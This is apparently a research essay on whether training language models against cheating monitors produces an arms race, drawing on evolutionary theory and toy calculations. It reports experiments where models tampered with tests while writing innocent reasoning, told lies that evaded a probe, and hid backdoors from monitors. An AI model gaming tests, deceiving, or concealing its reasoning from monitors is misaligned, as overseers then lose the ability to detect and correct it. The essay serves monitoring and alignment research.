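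Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms that draw many candidate parameter settings from a bell curve around the current mean, score them, and move the mean to their score-weighted average. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) shows that, in the limit of large samples, the mean follows Lande's equation exactly, with the spread of the candidates in place of G. Developers of language models mostly use gradient methods instead, where the match is looser. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from samples, can faithfully simulate an asexual population once it includes random noise of a particular size to represent genetic drift. The popular Adam optimiser needs a further change because its momentum term has no proper evolutionary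 equivalent.

Grimmer also criticises Frank's law as a classification that can label the parts of almost any optimiser without showing whether an evolutionary process could produce it. This criticism seems right. If Newton's method and Bayesian updating fit the same formula as natural selection, then finding that training fits it too is only weak evidence that training will behave like one side of an arms race with monitors. The formula is still useful for separating selection strength from the capacity to respond.

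### Where the likeness fails

Lande's equation uses the logarithm of fitness, so selection depends on proportional gains. If fitness were the share of encounters an animal survives, raising that share from 1% to 2% would double fitness, while raising it from 50% to 51% would increase it by only 2%. A plain reward gradient depends on absolute gains, which are 0.01 in both cases. A population that nearly always fails can therefore be under strong selection to improve, while a model that the monitor nearly always catches cheating may get only a weak training signal.

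A simple calculation shows a related difference for rare behaviours. Let p be the share of a population with some all-or-nothing trait, and s the resulting advantage in relative fitness. The Price equation then gives

Δp = s · p(1 − p)

where p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait. Now suppose a single parameter x controls how often a model uses some trick, through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and that using the trick raises reward by r. The gradient with respect to x is r · p(1 − p), so the variance appears here as well. But the step changes x rather than p, and converting one into the other brings in the same factor again:

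Δp ≈ η · r · [p(1 − p)]²

If p is 1%, and both s and η · r are 0.1, natural selection raises the share from 1% to about 1.1% in one generation. The gradient step raises it to about 1.001%, roughly a hundredth of the gain. At p = 50%, natural selection's gain is only four times as large. Real models have billions of parameters that influence many behaviours at once, and some training algorithms rescale the rewards, so the factor of a hundred shouldn't be taken as a prediction for an actual run. Still, a thousand steps that greatly increase the share of an already common trick can leave the share of a rare one almost unchanged.

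A very rare trick may never appear in the sample. Wong and colleagues' coding experiment included roughly 100,000 attempts, so a trick with a constant one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have had only about a 10% chance of occurring at all.

Vanchurin notes that many studies have measured heritable variation, but none has directly measured the random part of evolutionary change. Different learning algorithms correspond to different relationships between the two, so no one can yet say which algorithm natural evolution most resembles.

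### Does faster evolution win?

Evolutionary theorists have studied the speed of evolution directly, usually with game theory. They generally expect faster evolution to help a species, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found an exception in *The Red King Effect*. When two species cooperate but compete over how to share the benefits, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share. In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explained that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", which lets it commit to threats and bargain more effectively.

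Their game has two stable arrangements. One gives species 1 a payoff of 2 and species 2 a payoff of 1, and the other does the reverse. If both species hold out for their favourite, each gets nothing, and if both give way, each gets k. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, point out that the slower species does better in the original model when k is above 1, but the faster species does better when k is below 1. A k below 1 is the more natural case of mutualism, since both species then prefer either arrangement to a failure to coordinate.

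The exception also depends on other details. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) found that faster evolution may win when many individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution wins when only two interact. In the model from *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015), rewards for cooperation or unequal payoffs can switch the advantage from one side to the other.

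Veller and colleagues also asked what "faster" means, which is the question premise 2 skips. They gave two finite populations separate values for generation time, mutation rate, population size and selection strength, then varied one at a time. In mutualism, generation time and mutation rate had no effect on which side did better in the long run when mutations were rare. Selection strength and population size did, and when k was small, the population under weaker selection came out ahead. So even the Red King effect turned out to depend mainly on how effectively selection acts and hardly at all on how many generations go by. (The long run may never arrive in large populations under strong selection, because they get stuck in one arrangement.)

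A model that cheats and a monitor that tries to catch it are in a different kind of game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the model can hide a cheat in one of two places and the monitor can check only one, the losing side benefits from switching, and then the other side does. In games like this, Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution helps in the long run, whether through shorter generations, more mutations, larger populations or stronger selection. Over only 50 generations, the mutation rate made no difference, but the other three still helped.

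This is the best theoretical support for premise 2, but their formula for rare mutations also implies a limit. Suppose new variants arise r times as often in population 1 as in population 2, because of either shorter generations or more mutations, and the two are otherwise alike. The time population 1 spends winning, divided by the time it spends losing, is

(1 + ρr) / (r + ρ),  with ρ = (1 + w)^(N−1)

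where N is the size of each population and w is the selection strength. With N = 50 and w = 0.05, the baseline values in their numerical examples, ρ is about 10.9. Two equally fast populations each win half the time. If population 1 is ten times as fast, it wins 84% of the time, and if it is a thousand times as fast, about 92%. No further increase in speed takes it noticeably higher. A faster supply of variants brings more good changes but also more bad ones, and some of the bad ones spread by chance. Only more effective selection can raise the ceiling.

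This may not carry over fully to training. The game has only two strategies on each side, so neither side can build up a lead, whereas a model might improve its concealment gradually over thousands of steps. A monitor that stays fixed for most of a run is also an extreme case of slow switching, since it does not switch at all until someone revises it.

### Many small steps and one large revision

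Lande's equation describes steps along a local slope. That fits changes to the trained model fairly well, but not changes to the monitor, which developers can replace all at once with something quite different.

Large steps risk overshooting, which Ridenhour illustrates with a single peak shaped like an upside-down parabola. Each update multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − c, where c is the step size times the curvature of the peak. If c is 0.5, the distance halves with each update. If c is 1.7, each update lands on the far side of the peak but 30% closer to it. If c is 2.2, each update lands on the far side and 20% farther away, so the process never settles. More capacity to respond therefore helps only up to a point. In evolution, a large heritable variance can cause the same overshoot as a large learning rate does in training.

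Ronald Fisher made a similar point about mutations in 1930. A very small random mutation has about an even chance of being beneficial, while a large one is almost always harmful because it overshoots the optimum. Developers can build several candidate monitors, test them on cheats they have already collected, and discard the ones that do worse, so they have less reason to prefer small revisions than if they changed monitors at random.

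Small steps also have a drawback, because they tend to lead to the nearest peak and stay there. In another of Ridenhour's examples, where a valley separates two peaks, a process that started near one peak and took small steps converged to that peak. When Ridenhour made the steps about four times larger in one direction, the first update jumped the valley and the process settled on the other peak. Developers can deliberately make a similar jump, for example by replacing a judge that reads code with a probe that reads activations. What the model has learned about evading the judge may then be of little use, though some of it could carry over.

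Ridenhour's theorems assume a fixed fitness function, which is roughly what a model has between two revisions of its monitor. Over that period, each training step improves fitness less as the model approaches a peak. Revising the monitor changes the fitness landscape, and the model has to start climbing again from its current position.

### A toy model of revision intervals

A toy model can show how the number of steps, their size and the quality of revisions combine. It is an invented illustration, not a published result, and it reuses the running-speed formula from McLean and colleagues. Think of concealment as the model's speed and discernment as the monitor's. Both vary from one attempt to the next along a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the monitor catches a cheat when its discernment exceeds the model's concealment. If d is the model's average lead, the monitor's recall is

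Φ(−d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, meaning the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When d is 0, recall is 50%.

Each training step increases the lead by

0.001 · exp(−d²/4)

The exponential comes from the slope of the recall formula. It represents selection strength, which weakens as the lead grows, as it did for running speed. The factor 0.001 is an arbitrary value that combines the size of the penalty, the learning rate and the remaining constants.

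If no one revises the monitor, recall falls as follows:

| Training steps | Model's lead (d) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,090 | 1 | 24% |
| 2,930 | 2 | 8% |
| 8,130 | 3 | 1.7% |

The model's lead over the monitor never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. Unlike the hungry predators in the biological version, the monitor does not respond to falling behind, so only the shrinking gradient slows the model.

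Now let the developers refit the monitor at regular intervals. A full refit brings d back to 0, and a half refit closes half of the gap. After a few rounds, recall settles into a regular cycle:

| Revision | Recall just before | Recall just after |
|---|---|---|
| Full refit every 5,000 steps | 3.5% | 50% |
| Full refit every 1,000 steps | 26% | 50% |
| Half refit every 1,000 steps | 15% | 30% |
| Half refit every 500 steps | 26% | 38% |

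With a full refit every 1,000 steps, the monitor's recall never drops below about 25%, so the trained model gains no lasting lead even though it updates 1,000 times as often. If each refit closes only half the gap, the monitor never fully catches up, but it doesn't keep falling further behind, because a larger gap also means a larger correction. Running these half refits every 500 steps raises the lowest recall to about the same level as full refits every 1,000 steps. The toy model assumes how much of the gap a refit closes, and experiments would have to measure this for real monitors.

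The result here depends on the number of steps between revisions multiplied by the 0.001, not on the number of steps alone. A developer who raised the learning rate or the penalty tenfold would need to revise ten times as often to get the same result, for example by refitting every 100 steps instead of every 1,000.

The toy model also gives a reason to favour large revisions. Suppose a redesign puts the monitor three units ahead, so that it catches 98% of cheats. The trained model then needs about 8,130 steps to catch up, because slightly better concealment hardly ever changes the verdict when nearly every cheat is obvious. If developers split the same improvement into three one-unit revisions, making each one when the trained model had caught up, the monitor would stay ahead for only about 3,270 steps in total. This result depends heavily on the bell curves, though, and a model that happened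 to find an entirely different trick could catch up much faster.

Several other assumptions in the toy model favour one side or the other. The spread on both sides stays fixed, so the trained model never runs short of variation. Concealment has no drawbacks, and the monitor faces no trade-off with false alarms. Recall covers only the cheats that occur, so the toy model leaves out any drop in cheating caused by the penalty. It also assumes that the monitor's verdict affects the reward at every step. If the monitor read only a random tenth of the attempts, with the same penalty for each flag, the trained model's lead would grow a tenth as fast. A full refit every 1,000 steps would then keep recall above 47%.

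## What penalising detected deception teaches a model

Premise 3 states that training steps push a model towards evading its monitors. When a flag lowers the reward, a model can avoid the loss either by cheating in a form the monitor misses or by not cheating. A rabbit has no equivalent of the second option. It can become faster or harder to see, but it remains prey, so every improvement in foxes puts it under pressure again. Rough-skinned newts came closest to escaping this pressure when they became poisonous, but garter snakes evolved resistance and the arms race continued. A model that does its tasks honestly is no longer in an arms race with its monitor. The monitor may still raise false alarms, but it has no misbehaviour to catch, so improving it puts little new pressure on the model.

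Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on which way out training finds first. Researchers have seen it find both, sometimes in the same run.

### Cheating that vanishes from the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, reported the first experiment to show a penalty teaching concealment. The researchers first ran a monitor without penalising the cheating it detected. While OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model, GPT-4o checked the coding attempts for cheating. Two cheats spread to nearly every task, and the researchers could identify them afterwards with a simple text search. GPT-4o had caught 95% of them when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could read only actions and outputs. It was a much weaker programmer than the model it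 checked, so it presumably relied more on plain statements of intent in the reasoning than on understanding the code.

Developers may want to build the verdict of a monitor this good into the reward. Baker and colleagues tested the effect by training a less advanced model on similar tasks. In each task, the model received a small codebase in which some tests failed, and it earned its reward by making all the tests pass. The model's instructions were to leave the tests alone, but it could edit them. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed with the model's edits to the tests and failed without them. This measure gives a lower bound on the amount of cheating because it misses other kinds, such as code that handles only the tested inputs.

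In the unpenalised run, the reward depended only on the tests. The model cheated more as training went on, and by the halfway point a GPT-4o monitor that read only its reasoning caught almost every cheat. The monitor stayed the same, but its recall rose because the model stated its intentions more often.

In the penalised run, an attempt earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. This model cheated less than the unpenalised one and produced more honest solutions throughout training. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall on the remaining cheats fell to nearly zero. In these cases, the model's reasoning read like an ordinary plan for fixing a bug, but the model then altered a test.

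So the penalty produced some honesty and some evasion. Cheating fell overall, which a developer might welcome, but a developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that it had stopped. The researchers knew it had continued because they had designed the tasks so that they could check for cheating independently, which is rarely possible in ordinary training.

The benefits also came earlier than the harm. Baker and colleagues compared the penalised model with one whose reward they left unchanged, using the same monitor only to discard flagged attempts and letting the model try up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalised model gave more honest solutions than the filtered one and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, cheats began to increase quickly among the penalised model's accepted solutions but stayed rare among the filtered model's. By the middle of training,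 however, so many of the filtered model's attempts were cheats that it often produced no acceptable attempt in 32. Stopping the penalised run early would have kept most of the benefit, but knowing when to stop would have required an independent measure of cheating.

The main limit of the experiment is that the monitor in these runs never saw the model's code. Baker and colleagues withheld it deliberately to isolate the effect on the reasoning, and they acknowledge that cheats this simple could survive only because the code was hidden. Altering a test also takes almost no planning, so the model could leave its intentions out of its reasoning and cheat just as well.

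Later work has removed some of these doubts. For example, the evasion that Wong and colleagues observed got past a judge that could see the code. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on programming exercises to pass the tests it could see while evading a reasoning monitor. The version they picked often failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those cheats. They picked it because it concealed its failures, so the figure shows how complete concealment can become but is weak evidence of how often it arises.

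### Training with a lie detector

A quite different result is also possible. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains several background facts given to an assistant, a question about them, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong lately with an entertainment app, and the facts include a fault that exposed children to unsuitable content.

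The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a probe to distinguish lies from true answers. They then simulated labellers choosing between the lie and the true answer in each remaining example. The labellers preferred the lie unless the probe flagged it, valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Their choices were partly random, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. This set-up is a hard test for honesty because the best strategy is to tell lies that the probe misses.

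An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then learned from these choices by one of two methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wong and colleagues also used, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and a second network trained to predict the labellers' preferences scored them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned only from the pairs already in the dataset. GRPO lets a model try new phrasings and learn which ones score well, while DPO gives it little opportunity to do so.

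Three of the resulting models show how far apart the outcomes were:

| Method | Probe's recall during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model had lied in about 22% of its answers, often in examples whose background facts described outsiders forcing it to lie. So the first and third models ended up more honest than the original, even though the labels rewarded successful lies more than the truth.

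With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were lies when the detector's recall was below a sharp threshold, and most were true when it was above. Cundy and Gleave give values for this threshold from about 60% to 75% in different parts of the paper. With DPO, lying rose gradually as recall fell and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

A simple calculation shows that the turning point is surprisingly high. If r is the probe's recall, a model that lied without any idea of which lies would get through would earn, on average,

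2·(1 − r) − 1·r = 2 − 3r

The truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more only when the probe's recall, r, is below a third. At a recall of 57%, it would earn 0.29 on average. The GRPO model lied almost all the time at that recall, so it must have learned to tell lies that the probe missed. The probe's recall on the dataset's lies was therefore a poor guide to its recall on the lies the model later told. DPO models behaved roughly as if they had learned how often the labellers preferred lies, but not which lies the probe missed.

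### Drift from the starting model

The third factor was a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. GRPO usually maximises

J = R − β·D_KL

where R is the reward and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed since training began. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of drift counts against the reward. Developers normally include this term to stop a model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

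When the probe's recall was around 70%, Cundy and Gleave found that this term largely determined the outcome. About 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. With β at 0.001, every answer opened with the same stock cautionary phrase, which evidently helped lies evade the probe. When recall was around 90%, changing β made much less difference.

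This makes sense if the starting model is mostly honest, because telling the truth then requires much less drift than an odd phrasing that fools the probe. For the same reason, the drift penalty would do no good if the starting model already knew how to deceive. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use the penalty this way, because reasoning models now tend to be trained with very low values of β.

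High recall worked partly because it left few examples of successful lies in the labels, so the network that scores the answers had little chance to learn to recognise them. In one version of the experiment, it identified about 70% of undetected lies when the probe's recall was near 60%, but only about 35% when recall was 88%. The authors point out that this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rate of lying changed far more abruptly than the network's ability to identify lies. Still, when they gave the scoring network more precise information about the rewards, GRPO needed a recall of about 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60%. Some of the honesty in these experiments may therefore reflect slow learning, and a system that learned faster from rare successes would find the evasive lies sooner.

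The experiment also made honesty unusually easy. The background facts always contained the true answer, so the model never had to solve a hard problem to be truthful. The researchers also applied the probe only to the original model's activations when labelling the data, so the trained model could have evaded it only through its choice of words, not by changing its own internal activity.

### Mistakes without a pattern

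The GRPO models could exploit the probe because its mistakes followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested artificial monitors whose mistakes were random. They took the correct verdict on whether each attempt was a cheat and reversed some verdicts at random, so that the monitors were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. Rephrasing a cheat doesn't make such a monitor more likely to miss it, so the only way to escape the penalty is to stop cheating. The 90% and 70% accurate monitors prevented reward hacking at least as well as real judges and probes with equal or higher measured accuracy.

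The rewards in that experiment explain much of this. A cheat earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. Against the 90% monitor, the expected reward for a cheat was therefore 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points. An honest attempt also earned the 0.5 points for compiling, and by the time cheating usually rose sharply, about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem. With one honest attempt in ten wrongly flagged, the expected reward for an honest attempt was higher, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25 points.

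But at the start of training, the model solved only about 20% of these problems. At that rate, an honest attempt is worth 0.8 points, the same as a cheat. So even with a monitor that the model cannot fool, training favours honesty only if the model's honest attempts succeed often enough.

Wong and colleagues also added easier problems, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and when hacking did take hold, it did so about 70 steps later on average. Runs with monitors showed the same trend. Easier problems don't improve detection, so the effect must come from giving the model more honest successes to learn from.

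### Rewards that conflict

In earlier experiments, training against a model's written reasoning sometimes produced concealment and sometimes didn't. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner et al., 2026) proposes a way to predict which will happen. It divides the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as passing tests, and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning, such as a monitor's penalty. The first part shapes the computation that the reasoning carries out, and the second shapes the words. The outcome depends on whether a model can satisfy both with reasoning that accurately describes what it is doing.

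The reward for outputs and the reward for reasoning are in conflict if no accurate reasoning can earn both. A model that can earn the output reward only by cheating, and loses points for mentioning a cheat, has to write reasoning that doesn't match its computation. The rewards are orthogonal if some accurate reasoning earns both. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still mention a cheat as clearly as it could in lower case. The rewards are aligned if reasoning that scores well also leads the model to better outputs, as when a reward for valid steps in a proof produces more correct proofs.

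Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks, in which a model either hid a flaw in a program or tracked a series of coin flips. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty conflicted with the output reward because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds, as the classification predicted. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. Current models have a strong tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome.

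The classification assumes that reasoning starts out transparent, so it does not apply to a model that already conceals things. It also depends on the model's ability, not just the rewards. In OpenAI's coding tasks, the penalty conflicted with the test reward when the model could pass only by cheating, but not when it could solve the problem honestly. A single training run probably contained tasks of both kinds, which would explain why the model became both more honest and more evasive. A developer can't tell from the reward rules alone which kind will be more common.

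Developers can also add a reward that works against concealment. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that carries information about the output that follows it. For each task, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for a pair compares two probabilities of its output:

log [ probability given its own reasoning / average probability given each reasoning in the group ]

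They divide this by the length of the output. Suppose the model writes the same bland plan whether it goes on to fix the bug or alter a test. Each output is then equally likely after any of the plans, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average, the ratio is 4 and the reward is positive. Anwar and colleagues had earlier added this term while training against a monitor, to keep the model from hiding its cheating.

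In the 2026 experiments, they used it afterwards, on the model whose cheats the monitor had almost always missed. To discourage the model from inventing a private code, they also penalised it if a given piece of reasoning began to lead to different outputs. The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding only the length of the reasoning raised recall to 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement. The model's concealment was therefore partly reversible, although the monitor still missed more than three in five cheats.

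### Evasions that are hard to learn

In most of these experiments, the model could avoid the penalty by being honest. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* removed that option. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems and to give each solution a hidden backdoor, a flaw that makes the program misbehave on certain rare inputs. The model earned a partial reward for a correct solution, more for a working backdoor, and still more for getting past the monitor. Before this training, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on reasoning that Sonnet 3.7 had rewritten to sound less suspicious.

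The researchers trained three versions of the model against three monitors, all based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. One monitor read only the finished code, without its comments. Another read the reasoning as well as the code. The third flagged an attempt if either of the first two did. They set each monitor's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of honest solutions. They then varied how much the model could write before answering, and measured how often it got a working backdoor past the monitor when its solution was otherwise correct.

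The model reasoned at length about how to hide the flaw from the code-only monitor, and its success rose slightly with nearly every doubling of the reasoning's length. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model learned to persuade it that fairly obvious backdoors were routine handling of special cases. The code-only monitor caught these backdoors. When the two monitors were combined, extra reasoning gave the model no advantage, and its performance barely improved during training.

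The two monitors were hard to evade together because the model needed to plan an intricate backdoor to get past the first and hide that planning to get past the second. Persuasion worked easily on one monitor but not on the other. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's setup, where the monitor read only the reasoning and the model could evade it by leaving something out. It does not show that combining monitors prevents every kind of evasion. The model may still have managed some backdoors that needed no reasoning, and the judge that Wong and colleagues used also lost accuracy against a cheat that required no planning.

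Concealment can also interfere with a model's work. Anthropic cites experiments by Stickland and colleagues in which models' success on honest tasks fell from 66.6% to 37.6% when they reasoned in a cipher. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates, across eleven models, an earlier finding that reasoning tends to stay monitorable when misrepresenting it would take computation. This trade-off is like the evolutionary one that limits the length of a gazelle's legs.

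How long this will last is uncertain. Anthropic used several orders of magnitude less computing power than companies use to train their products, and Sonnet 3.7 is much less capable than current models. OpenAI tested whether reasoning models could control what their chains of thought looked like, and took their poor performance as a sign that they might also struggle to hide things from monitors. In those tests, larger models had somewhat more control, while more training after the initial stage reduced it. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and it would be unwise to count on models remaining bad at controlling their chains of thought.

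### When a penalty favours evasion

The two ways of escaping a penalty can be put into one formula. Let q be the share of attempts in which the model cheats, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and a flag subtracts P. A cheat always passes, while an honest attempt passes with probability s. Like the toy model of revision intervals, this is an invented simplification. The expected reward is

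J = q·(1 − P·r) + (1 − q)·(s − P·f)

A small increase in cheating changes the expected reward at the rate

∂J/∂q = (1 − s) − P·(r − f)

so training reduces cheating when P·(r − f) is greater than 1 − s. A small fall in recall raises the expected reward at the rate

−∂J/∂r = P·q

This second rate is the selection strength on concealment. It is never negative, so premise 3 is right in a limited sense. As long as a model cheats at all and flags reduce its reward, training favours hiding the cheats. But the rate is proportional to q, so if cheating falls from 40% of attempts to 1%, selection for concealment becomes forty times weaker.

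With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the recall needed to make cheating decline varies widely:

| Honest success rate (s) | Penalty for a flag (P) | Recall above which cheating declines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 95% |
| 30% | 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 1 | 45% |
| 30% | 2 | 40% |

Using easier problems to raise the success rate from 30% to 60% helps almost as much as doubling the penalty. Doubling the penalty also doubles the selection for concealment, which easier problems don't increase.

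The outcome then depends on whether the model learns to stop cheating faster than it learns to hide it. Suppose the monitor in the second row starts with a recall of 90%. Cheating declines at first. If it nearly disappears while recall is still above 75%, little pressure to conceal remains and the model stays mostly honest. If recall drops below 75% while the model is still cheating fairly often, cheating again earns more reward on average than honesty. More cheating strengthens the selection for concealment, which lowers recall further. Two runs with almost the same monitor could therefore end very differently. The abrupt change that Cundy and Gleave saw with GRPO resembles this, although their reward scheme differed.

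On this account, a penalty favours evasion when the model rarely succeeds honestly, when the monitor's recall is too low for the size of the penalty, or when hiding is quicker to learn. The last is likely if the monitor makes predictable mistakes, some of the model's own attempts happen to exploit them, and hiding a cheat does not make it less likely to work. The OpenAI experiment met nearly all of these conditions, but in the DPO runs the model had little chance to explore, and against Anthropic's combined monitor hiding interfered with planning.

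Wong and colleagues' probe results partly support this account. Their model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Its internal activity shifted to produce lower probe scores only after cheating had become common, as one would expect if selection for concealment grows with q. But they also trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs in the same environment and used it in runs with a different data order. Although this probe kept cheating down, the model's activity still shifted, lowering the probe's scores by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

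False alarms are one possible reason. In the formula, making honest attempts look less suspicious increases reward at a rate of P·(1 − q), which is greatest when the model hardly cheats. Cundy and Gleave found a hint of the same effect in a version of their experiment that penalised every flagged answer, including true ones. Lying became more common again as they pushed recall above 90% and false alarms increased, though these results were preliminary and one run accounted for much of the rise in lying. An honest model may therefore still drift away from what its monitor can recognise, which would make the monitor less useful if the model later began to cheat.

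## How much of the training signal carries the monitor's verdict

The formula P·q for selection on concealment assumes that the monitor reads every attempt and that every flag changes the reward. If either assumption fails, counting training steps overstates the pressure on the model. Premise 3 therefore holds in a given run to the extent that the reward varies with what the monitor can detect.

### Differences in reward

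Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write out the calculation for training that compares attempts at the same problem. The model makes G attempts, and each one gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

Each attempt affects the gradient step in proportion to its advantage. Now suppose the reward is the sum of a task score T and a verdict V, where V is −1 for a flagged attempt and 0 for any other. The advantage splits in the same way:

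A_i = (T_i − T̄) + (V_i − V̄)

The verdict affects training only through groups in which the monitor flags some attempts and not others. If it flags none or all of the eight attempts in a group, the verdict's part is zero for every attempt. If it flags one, that attempt gets −0.875 from the verdict and the other seven get +0.125 each, whether or not they are honest.

The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. In it, selection for concealment is the covariance, across attempts, between how well an attempt hides a cheat and how much reward it earns. A reward based only on test results adds nothing to this covariance unless well-hidden cheats also happen to pass more tests.

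So the pressure from a penalty can fade while training continues at full speed. In OpenAI's coding experiment, for example, once the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero, few groups can have contained a flagged cheat, so further training steps would have done little to improve concealment.

### Enemies the model seldom meets

The rare-enemy principle has a close counterpart in training, where an attempt counts as an encounter with the monitor only if the verdict changes the reward. If a monitor reads everything but its flags only go into a log, no such encounters occur, however long the run.

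The rarity of the behaviour matters even more. In the one-parameter calculation used to compare training with natural selection, each step changed a behaviour's share of attempts, p, by about η·r·[p(1−p)]². If η·r is 0.1, a penalty takes about 50 steps to halve a behaviour that occurs in half of all attempts, but about 10,000 steps to halve one that occurs in one attempt in a thousand. If the penalty also applies to only 1.5% of attempts, halving the rarer behaviour takes about 670,000 steps. A real model uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so training on a common behaviour could suppress a related rare one much sooner.

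The parallel with biology is weaker for other causes of death, which reduce selection on prey to escape predators in McLean and colleagues' model. Other sources of variation in reward add noise, but they don't reduce a verdict's average effect unless the algorithm divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, as the original GRPO does. In that case, if task scores vary ten times as widely, a flag has roughly a tenth of the effect.

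### Penalties on outputs that reach the reasoning

Training can make a model harder to monitor even when the monitor's verdict is not part of the reward. To keep the model's reasoning informative, developers may let graders (the programs or models whose scores feed into the reward) read only its outputs. But penalizing outputs can also change reasoning that no grader has read.

Suppose the model answers a question q by writing reasoning c and then an output o. Let A_T be the part of the attempt's advantage that comes from the task, and A_P the part that comes from a penalty on the output. The attempt then contributes

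(A_T + A_P) · ∇log π(c | q) + (A_T + A_P) · ∇log π(o | c, q)

to the gradient. Here π is the probability that the model gives to a text, and each ∇log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that text more likely.

A_P multiplies the reasoning term even though the grader received only the output. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking outputs, which avoid the penalty, so training also reinforces the reasoning, an effect called conditional spillover. Parametric spillover occurs because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a change that makes outputs look innocent can do the same for everything the model writes.

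Each mechanism has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes A_P from the reasoning term, so only task success shapes the reasoning directly. The mind and face arrangement uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output.

| Training method | Does the output penalty act on the reasoning term? | Do reasoning and output share parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Yes |
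| Reward targeting | No | Yes |
| Mind and face | Yes | No |
| Both together | No | No |

Researchers tested these methods on Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, averaging ten runs for each result. In one task, the model solved a puzzle and submitted its answer by running a script. The only reliable way to find the answer was to read it in the script's code. The researchers penalised any output containing the word "verifier", which the prompt used for the script. The word disappeared from the reasoning as well as the outputs, but the model kept reading the answer from the code. With both remedies, the word appeared in about 85% of the reasoning, and the model still earned nearly full reward.

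The effect was smaller when a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the code. The same check, applied to the reasoning, found such mentions 17% of the time without a penalty and 6% with one. With both remedies, that rate rose to about 21%, and the reward rose from 0.45 to about 0.53.

The other two tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing out the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded form also disappeared from its reasoning, and the combined remedies restored most of it without lowering the reward. In the other, the model answered questions that came with a hint giving away the answer. The combined remedies kept mentions of the hint in the reasoning at about their unpenalised level, but the model earned almost no reward.

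These experiments show that hiding reasoning from a grader does not fully protect it. They are weaker evidence of how much spillover to expect in a commercial model, because the tasks were designed so that success required the penalised behaviour, and the penalty applied throughout training. A model that could succeed honestly, or that was rarely penalised, would be under less pressure.

Parts of the training objective that involve no grader may also affect the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to exploit loopholes despite instructions not to. The model's reasoning matched its actions only in the run without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A possible explanation is that the starting model seldom announces that it will disobey, so the penalty kept such announcements out of the reasoning while the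 reward changed the outputs. With only one run of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

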